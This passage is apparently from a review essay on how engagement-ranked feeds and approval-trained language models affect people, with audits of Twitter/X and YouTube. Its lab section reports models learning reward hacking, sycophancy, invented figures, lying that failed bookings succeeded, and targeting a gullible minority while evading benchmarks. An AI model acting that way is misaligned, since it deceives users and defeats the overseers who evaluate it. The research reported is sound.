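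The engineers could not detect the problem from session length alone. If the content had improved so much that the reflective self wanted 14 items, the session would also have lasted 14 items, but the net benefit would have been 28 instead of 1. A well-meaning outsider would have the same difficulty. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed by the user's past activity, which would promote the same moreish posts.

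Some moreishness can be good for the user, because gripping content is often better content too. If each item's value in the example above rises with *p*, from 3 towards 4, the user is best off when *p* is about 0.55. Sessions are longest when *p* is about 0.94, but the user gets nothing from them. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value when impulse plays no part. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have covered what they needed. Maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

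This model explains how a feed can fill up with posts that its readers would not choose on reflection, which matches what Milli and colleagues found for political posts on Twitter. Beliefs and tastes stay fixed in the model, so explaining a shift in beliefs requires the further assumption that people absorb something from posts they did not want to read.

The result depends on the impulse being strong, and on treating the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones. The second assumption is a value judgement that no data can settle, but platforms could use surveys to test how strong the impulse is. In the model, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer if impulse tends to outlast interest (*p* greater than *q*), and eventually rise if interest tends to outlast impulse. If people reported being happiest after their longest sessions, that would be evidence against impulse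 outlasting interest. The comparison should be between sessions of similar users, because the theorem assumes the same *p* and *q* throughout. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they stayed about that long, *p* must be small.

### Products that look better than they are

In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023), a platform does harm because it knows more than its users about the products it offers, not because it knows too little about its users, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The platform offers a user one product at a time, and each product is either good or bad. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that a feature such as an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides their faults for a while. Users know that some products are glossy but cannot tell which ones, while the platform can because it has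 observed similar users.

Suppose a customer thinks a product is as likely to be good as bad, that half of all bad products are glossy and, for simplicity, that gloss never wears off. A long spell without faults then rules out only a bad product without gloss. The remaining possibilities are a good product, which started with a 50% chance, and a glossy bad one, which started with 25%, so the customer's confidence that the product is good rises from one half to two thirds. The platform raises its price to match. If the product is glossy, the platform knew from the start that it was bad, because good products are never glossy in this model.

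Who gains from the platform's knowledge depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, pushing a glossy product brings little profit before customers find out what it is really like, so the platform steers them away from such products, which benefits customers. If it lasts, the platform steers them towards glossy products. Under some further conditions, a larger catalogue then makes customers worse off, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from. The journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), reaches the same conclusions.

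This platform profits from changing what people believe, unlike the well-meaning one that maximises session length. But a system trained only on revenue might learn the same policy without anyone at the company wanting to mislead customers.

The harm depends on customers inferring nothing from what the platform chooses to offer them. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if customers took any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could be unable to use its knowledge. They leave open whether people will learn to be this suspicious, and they call for empirical work on how common the behaviour is. Evidence that shoppers already think less of whatever a platform promotes, or that promoted products turn out as well in the long run as the rest, would count against the model. The model does not fit news feeds neatly, because feeds do not charge by the post. The nearest equivalent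 to a product's lasting gloss is perhaps a false headline that most readers never have reason to check.

### Tastes that follow the recommendations

The users in these two models have fixed tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes respond to what the system shows. They write a user's interest in an item as a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In their simplest version, each showing changes it like this:

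μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*

Here *b* is a constant push, and *k* says how far the change depends on the interest the user already has. The value of *k* determines what happens if the system keeps showing the item:

- **If *k* is above 0,** interest feeds on itself and runs away. With *k* = 0.1 and *b* = 0, an interest of 1 becomes 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. A dislike grows in the same way.
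- **If *k* is between −2 and 0,** interest settles at −*b*/*k*. With *k* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.2 it ends up at 2, wherever it started.
- **If *k* is below −2,** interest swings back and forth, further each time.

This equation has no term for the recommender, which controls only how often the equation applies. The recommender therefore determines how fast interest runs away, but whether it does so depends on the user's psychology. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version with random variation, in which interest runs away if it tends to rise once it is high and to fall once it is low. They call these conditions mild, but they exclude people who get bored, because the tendency must never fade as interest grows.

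They then simulated a user with 100 items to choose from and five recommenders that each showed five items at a time. Clicking on an item moved the user's interest in it one way, and seeing it without clicking moved that interest the other way. Every recommender that used predictions soon narrowed to a handful of items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed with it. One of these recommenders ranked items only by the user's current interest, so the effect does not require a system that plans ahead. Random recommendations also moved the user's interests, but much more slowly.

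When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the accurate recommender, the user's interests moved to extremes faster, because the noise helped the system find the items the user was most susceptible to. Larger amounts of noise slowed this down again. The best remedy they found was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item has to be shown indefinitely.

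These simulations leave out what the engineers would see. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a common type of recommender that estimates each user's tastes on the assumption that they never change. In fact, each recommendation pulls the user's tastes towards the item:

ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + βₜ(*w* − ψₜ)

Here the vector ψ stands for the user's tastes and *w* for the recommended item. If β is 0.1, the user's tastes move a tenth of the way towards the item. β shrinks over time, on the assumption that people's tastes become more settled. The system keeps an estimate θ of these tastes and recommends item *i* with a probability proportional to exp(*a wᵢ*·θ). The number *a* sets how strongly the system favours items that match this estimate, and when *a* is zero it recommends at random.

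Lankireddy and colleagues show that the process can reach equilibrium only when the user's tastes equal the average of what the system recommends and the system's estimate equals those tastes. At that point, the system's predictions are wrong only by random noise. An engineer who checked them would find them very accurate and have no reason to suspect that the user's tastes had ever been different.

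If *a* is below 2/‖*W*‖², where ‖*W*‖ measures the size of the table of item attributes, a user has only one possible end point, whatever their original tastes. With a large *a* there can be several, and the original tastes help decide which item the user gets locked into. In one example with three items, three users with different starting tastes all ended up alike when *a* was 7 but not when it was 8. In that example the formula guarantees a single end point only when *a* is below 1, so the bound is conservative.

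With many users, a system that strongly favours its best guess sorts people into groups that each prefer one item. Users can also affect one another through the system. In a simulation with three users, one made only 2% of the visits and had a profile similar to a heavy user's. The system had too little data to tell the two apart, so it gave them similar recommendations and their tastes became the same. When the light user visited more often, the two users' tastes diverged.

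These results all depend on the assumption that people come to like what they see. In Lankireddy and colleagues' equation, a recommendation always draws users towards an item, even one they hated, and nothing outside the system influences them. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens that found recommendations narrowing over time, but this does not confirm the assumption, because a system gradually learning a fixed taste would also narrow its recommendations. A better test would be to show some randomly chosen people extra items of one kind and later measure how much they wanted that kind. If their interest was no higher than other people's, or soon returned to its old level, that would count against the runaway case. Clicks on an ordinary feed could not measure this interest, because people can click only on what the feed shows them.

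The assumption that recommendations draw people towards the views they express is far from universal in this literature. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models someone who deliberately pushes a whole population towards a chosen opinion and can fail by pushing too hard. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and people discount a message more heavily the further it lies from their own view. With the paper's example settings, a constant message at 0.5 brings everyone to 0.5, but a message at 0.9 leaves a population that starts at 0 stuck at about 0.05. This result relies on the questionable assumption that a message people reject pulls them towards 0 instead of leaving them where they were. To the extent that people engage with views close to their own, an engagement ranking would avoid messages that are too far from their views, without anyone planning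 it.

### Writers who follow the ranking

Ranking gives writers a reason to change what they produce, even if readers never change. Suppose ten writers share 1,000 views in proportion to their posts' scores, and that a measured post scores 1 and a taunt scores 2. If all ten write measured posts, each gets 100 views. If one switches to taunts, that writer gets 182. Once all ten have switched, each is back to 100, but a writer who returned to measured posts would get only 53. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody can gain by switching alone. Every writer now posts taunts, although neither the writers nor the platform get more views than before.

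People who avoid the feed also encounter these posts, because a politician who has learned to write for the ranking may use the same lines in a speech, and a newspaper may print them. Political parties have told Facebook that they adapted to its ranking in this way. A chronological feed also contains these posts, because the same people write for it.

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, combine adapting creators with users whose opinions also move. On a single topic, where *u* stands for the users' opinions and *c* for the creators', the model is:

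*u*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − Λ)(*A u*ₜ + *B*ₜ*c*ₜ) + Λ*u*₀

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − Γ)(*E c*ₜ + *C*ₜ*u*ₜ) + Γ*c*₀

In the first line, a user's next opinion is a blend of the current opinions of the user and their friends (weighted by *A*), the recommended creator's opinion (*B*), and the opinion the user started with, weighted by the user's stubbornness, Λ. In the second line, a creator's next position is a blend of their current position (*E*), their audience's opinions (*C*), and their own starting point, weighted by their stubbornness, Γ. For example, if a creator starts at 0.2, their audience averages 0.6, Γ is 0.1, and *E* and *C* are both 0.5, the creator's next position is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 0.02, or 0.38.

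Schüepp and colleagues model a recommender that matches users with creators whose opinions are close to a reference point. If it is set only to satisfy users, the reference point is the user's own opinion. They show that creators then form clusters, because each creator hears only from the users the recommender sends, who already roughly agree, and moves towards them. In their experiments, ranking for engagement alone also made users' opinions more clustered. When creators move towards their audience, matches become closer, which tends to raise the recommender's score. The recommender does not take this into account when it picks the best match at each step.

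Schüepp and colleagues propose choosing the reference point with the user's social network in mind. Including friends of friends and more distant contacts, rather than only close contacts, reduces the number of clusters but makes users somewhat less satisfied. Ordinary attempts to diversify a feed may not be enough. The paper cites earlier work in which such measures failed to prevent polarisation once creators adapted to their audiences.

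Every user in the model receives recommendations, so the model does not directly represent people who stay off the platform. Its friendship term shows how the feed could still affect them, since creators influence users, who in turn influence their friends.

Two assumptions produce the clusters. The first is that people engage most with views like their own. Schüepp and colleagues assume this by defining satisfaction as closeness of opinion, so their model leaves out users who reply furiously to the other side. If furious replies drive the ranking, it will not match people with views like their own, and creators will face different incentives. The second assumption is that creators move towards their audience. Committed activists may not do this, and journalists who are paid regardless of reach may not either.

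Researchers can test the second assumption when a platform changes its ranking weights. If creators adapt, the same accounts should start to write differently after the change, and more so on that platform than elsewhere. If each account writes as before and only the mix of popular accounts changes, the ranking is selecting among writers without changing how they write. Readers of the feed might not notice the difference, but people outside it would, because writers who have not changed will not change their speeches and newspaper columns either.

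## Laboratory experiments on language models trained for approval

The users and writers in these formal models follow rules that a researcher wrote. With language models, researchers can run the training and compare what a system writes before and after. They still have to simulate most of the audience, but the flattery and falsehoods come from the training without anyone programming them.

### How approval becomes a training signal

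A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the signals in ChatGPT's score, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so the score resembles a feed's ranking formula.

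Approval can come from paid annotators, users who press a thumbs-up button, or another model that imitates them, but it is only an indirect measure of quality. A rater who can't check a fact may prefer a confident wrong answer, and a user who describes a quarrel may prefer to hear that the other person started it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this problem as reward hacking, in which a model learns to please its rater instead of doing the task. Some models have raised their scores just by writing longer answers.

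Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. In the user studies of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a chatbot with an objective manner 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and a heavily flattering one 4.47. But they exchanged about as many messages per discussion with the objective chatbot (3.57) as with the flattering one (3.28). Training on these ratings would have rewarded flattery, but training on conversation length would not have.

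### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models train on an audience's choices. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay true to the source. In the social media prompt, for example, they requested a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

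For each training item, the model wrote two versions, and each of 20 simulated people picked one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 from short character sketches. The two sketches printed in the paper describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write more like the version the audience preferred and discards the other. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments on both versions, since a comment carries more information than a vote.

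To measure success, El and Zou had the trained model compete against its untrained self. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o check every message for problems such as misrepresentation, populist language and invented figures. Their summary reports these pairs:

- **Sales:** 6.3% more sales, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- **Elections:** 4.9% more votes, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
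- **Social media:** 7.5% more engagement, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour.

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests. The harms are relative changes, mostly in rates that were already low. The sales and election pairs combine results from different training runs, whereas each row in the table comes from a single run.

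| Task, model and training method | Wins above 50% | Harm measured | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | Invented figures | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
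| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

After training, the number of Qwen's posts with invented figures nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. In one example, an article said a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. But the same training made Llama's posts more popular while reducing their invented figures. Even after training, Qwen invented figures less often than Llama.

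The evidence on deceptive marketing is much weaker. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the remaining check.

The test for disinformation was also crude. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained any figure that was not in the source. This catches the two extra deaths in Quetta, but it would also flag a correct figure from elsewhere and miss a false claim with no number in it. Human evaluators reviewed 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on each type of harm and agreed with 18 of them for every type except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed with 16.

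El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Populist language rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but invented election figures did not increase on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Models can evidently win over an audience by means other than falsehood, and how much falsehood training produces depends on the model and on what the audience likes.

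Thirty-eight people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after text-feedback training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. Simulated shoppers therefore seem a reasonable guide to which pitches appeal to people. The test does not show that people preferred the pitches because of false claims, and the participants had no product to check. In one pitch the model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone. A real buyer might notice and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users may penalise such fabrication.

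El and Zou's experiment still adds something to the models of writers who follow a ranking, which assume that writers adapt to whatever scores well. El and Zou told the language models to stick to the source and wrote no rule in favour of populist language or invented figures, but training on the more popular draft sometimes increased both.

### Learning which users to manipulate

An earlier experiment produced much larger changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They chose four settings where they expected trouble:

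- **Therapy:** users want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and like a chatbot that encourages them.
- **Political questions:** users reveal their own opinion in the way they ask.
- **Booking:** users want a ticket, but the booking tool fails and they cannot see the error.
- **Advice:** users are undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

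The advice setting most closely matches the theory that a system can score better by changing its users. In this simulation, people who took the harmful step had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made people much more likely to take the step. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, but even in conversations only two turns long, the model learned to influence what a user did to get a better rating later. Training on conversations of up to ten turns did not make the behaviour much worse, apparently because the training became unstable.

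Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to take drugs, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while behaving well with everyone else. If it had to treat everyone alike, it would do best by giving good advice, which 98% of users reward, but telling the two groups apart lets it win approval from both. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held without that hint. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

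Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were poor at detecting the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour barely decreased, although the model did better on safety tests. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of their trips. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

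When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This is weak evidence about what the model was optimising for, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

All of these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues also cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites recent evidence that models exploit flawed scores more strategically as they become more capable, which suggests that the problem may grow. It also lists defences that researchers have tried, such as combining several scoring models. These can help when the score is a poor measure of what people like, but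 if people like flattery, a more accurate measure of their approval will still reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial chatbot soon developed a milder form of this behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

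*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The post-mortem reports no test with only the thumbs signal removed, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

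Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, as one would expect with a flattering model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

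OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so the company probably did not want the update to make GPT-4o sycophantic. But it had been discussing that risk for a while, so the problem was foreseeable. The post-mortem gives no estimate of whether the update changed anyone's beliefs.

### What flattery does to people

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to different chatbots to test the effects of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more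 likely to use it again. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute, had similar results. The advice had the same effect on people's judgement whether they were told it came from a human or an AI.

These experiments compare flattery with disapproval, so they can't show how either compares with using no chatbot. The difference between the groups may have arisen because flattery made people stubborn or because disapproval made them contrite. A neutral chatbot would have helped separate these effects, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as agreement.

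*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants also viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. However, these chatbots were more sycophantic than ordinary ones, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that research.

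Conlon and Schwardmann ran a more direct test of whether ordinary chatbots push people further the way they already lean. Each of 1,510 people faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much to invest in shares. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to widen it.

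Users' views probably converged because even a biased adviser can tell people things they had not considered. If 62% of the arguments support the user, 38% do not, and some of those may be new to the user. Users may also discount flattery they expect. To test the effect of more flattery, Conlon and Schwardmann told another version of the chatbot to help users feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share of supporting arguments to 77%. The convergence almost disappeared, but these users still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot.

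Most of these decisions involved money, and few people build their identity around such choices, so advice about a quarrel or an election may work differently. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can also make people overconfident. In its experiment, people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. If someone guesses "even numbers" when the rule is really "any numbers in increasing order", and the chatbot supplies only even numbers, every example seems to confirm the guess. With an unmodified GPT model, people's confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds.

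Most of this research measures people soon after a short conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which people discussed personal dilemmas with sycophantic AI over weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but did not increase their intellectual humility or their sense of connection to people in their lives. The effect on a whole public can't be worked out from these experiments, because it also depends on how often people ask chatbots about contested matters, how long any change lasts, and how often a friend or a newspaper corrects it.

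### Flattery in current models

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models from around the time of GPT-4o affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models' responses supported the writer 51% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann have since sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the view the user leaned towards than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

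Anthropic reports, from its own measurements, that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it gives overly discouraging replies slightly more often. A model can flatter people less and still mostly give them arguments for their own side.

Users may want about as much flattery as they already get, which would explain why flattery has not kept increasing even if approval rewards it. Training on their approval would then keep flattery near its present level, and a company that tried to remove it would get lower ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated the ordinary chatbot about as highly as the flattering ones, but rated the objective one lower on respect.

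## Audits of what engagement ranking shows people

Outside researchers can't retrain a running system like Twitter the way they can retrain a small language model, so they usually audit it instead. They record what it shows to real users or automated accounts and compare that with another feed.

### Two feeds for the same person

Milli and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the top ten ranked posts while an overlay hid the page, and the researchers fetched ten chronological posts at the same time. Participants then took a survey that showed them all the posts in random order. For each post, they said what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also said whether the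 author was hostile to the other side and how the post made them feel about each side.

Earlier research had found that angry posts get more engagement, but people may see angry posts because they follow angry accounts. Following angry accounts makes a person's chronological feed angry too, so that choice alone cannot explain a difference between their chronological and engagement-ranked feeds.

The table shows how far the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

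| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked posts were also sadder (0.22 SD), more anxious (0.23 SD) and more partisan (0.24 SD). Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and 0.08 SD better about their own. The ranked feed made readers feel more of every emotion, including happiness (0.12 SD), whereas Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make them happier and less angry, since platforms want them to come back. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the posts in place of the readers, so the result does not depend on partisans seeing anger that isn't there.

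Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, but an unranked feed would have served them better for political posts.

The two feeds differ in more than the order of posts, because Twitter's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Those posts may account for some of the extra anger. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people follow accounts that it has shown them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they answered questions about every post, whereas people normally scroll past most of them.

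Another audit from early 2023, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* by Bouchaud and colleagues, also found that the ranking picked more emotional posts. The ranking cut the visibility of posts with no likes by about 88%.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same survey to build a third feed, based on users' stated preferences. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring of each user's roughly twenty posts, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

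The feed ranked by what users said they wanted was also more one-sided. It was less partisan than the engagement feed almost entirely because it dropped posts by the reader's opponents, and less hostile almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

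With only three possible answers, many posts tie, so Milli and colleagues tried breaking the ties in favour of less hostile posts. This greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided. But it requires somebody at the company to decide that hostility is bad, a judgement that engineers who defer to the data try to avoid.

The pool of posts was small and engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so the one-sidedness may partly reflect a shortage of civil posts from opponents. The one-sidedness may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference instead reduced people's exposure to their own group.

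It is unclear whether ranking by users' stated preferences would cost platforms money. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so stated preferences are harder to predict. But many platforms already use some survey data in their rankings, and Milli and colleagues report that doing so can make users more likely to return.

### Posts that people answer but do not value

A feed that ranks posts by engagement may favour posts users don't want, because people also reply to posts they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined this possibility with 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, from a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and societal security, and compared these with the values users said they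 held. They considered only posts from accounts each user followed, so posts from strangers can't explain any mismatch.

Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted, on a scale where 1 means the same order of values and −1 the reverse. The ranking promoted rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted caring and dependability. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

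The amplification figures seem to be estimates across users. If so, the negative correlation means that the ranking amplifies values the typical user considers less important, not that the system infers each person's values and shows them the opposite.

Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies did not, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative (−0.07). Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the system learns from those replies to show them more such posts. They cite Twitter's 2023 documentation as giving a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, half the ratio in CSMaP's reading.

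The evidence for the loop is thin. The study recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

X has since replaced much of the system that these audits measured. In January 2026, it announced a ranking model adapted from the language model Grok-1. According to PPC Land, the model predicts engagement without hand-designed features. In July, MediaPost reported that X had fixed a fault that may have filled people's main feeds with accounts they did not follow. If it did, the fault may have caused some of the arguing on the app.

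Mick reports that by December a reply between two people who follow each other was worth 20 points and a like 0.708, so the reply counted about 28 times as much. In August, a reply had counted ten times as much as a like. The code also contained a 70% cut for strangers' posts with unusually many reposts per like, a pattern X calls "negativity", but X had not switched the cut on.

X may give reading time more weight in future. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said in October that X was developing models to predict how long people view a post and whether they read to the end. X has not explained how much these predictions will count towards a post's ranking. Using them might favour thoughtful posts over bait, but people also linger over posts that annoy them.

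A new audit would need to look further down the feed than Milli and colleagues did. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the August code, describes a boost that lifts little-seen posts by small accounts to around 15th or 16th place, which an audit of the first ten posts would miss.

### Which politicians gained reach

Twitter audited its own feed, with access that outsiders lack. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021; journal version 2022), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared this group with users of the ranked feed. Across seven countries, they counted how many people in each group saw at least one post by a party's legislators between April and August 2020. Amplification of 100% means the ranked feed gave a party twice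 the audience it would have had on the chronological feed.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but in six of the seven countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gaps were largest in Canada, where reach rose 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, where it rose 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that ranking favours extreme parties.

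However, individual politicians on the right gained no more than those on the left. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians. On the chronological feed, each reaches 100 people, with no overlap. On the ranked feed, each reaches 200. Each politician's reach has doubled, but the party's reach rises from 200 people to 400 only if the ranked audiences are separate. If both politicians reach the same 200 people, the party's reach stays at 200.

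The researchers could not say why the right gained more, though they suggested that parties may use Twitter differently. Most of them worked at Twitter, so even people inside a company may be unable to explain a political tilt in its ranking. A tilt is therefore poor evidence that anyone intended it. The study probably underestimated the gap, because people on the chronological feed also saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and retweeted.

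Outside researchers have also used automated accounts to look for a political tilt. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 such accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure among people who did not follow them. Musk owned X by then, and such an audit cannot show whether a tilt comes from a political decision or is a by-product of ranking by engagement. But Twitter had reported a tilt to the right a year before he bought it.

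### The dispute over YouTube

In the late 2010s, critics argued that YouTube radicalised its viewers by recommending videos that were each slightly more extreme than the last, so that someone who started with ordinary political commentary might end up watching white nationalists. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) notes that YouTube has said recommendations account for more than 70% of viewing time, so there was clearly an opportunity for this to happen.

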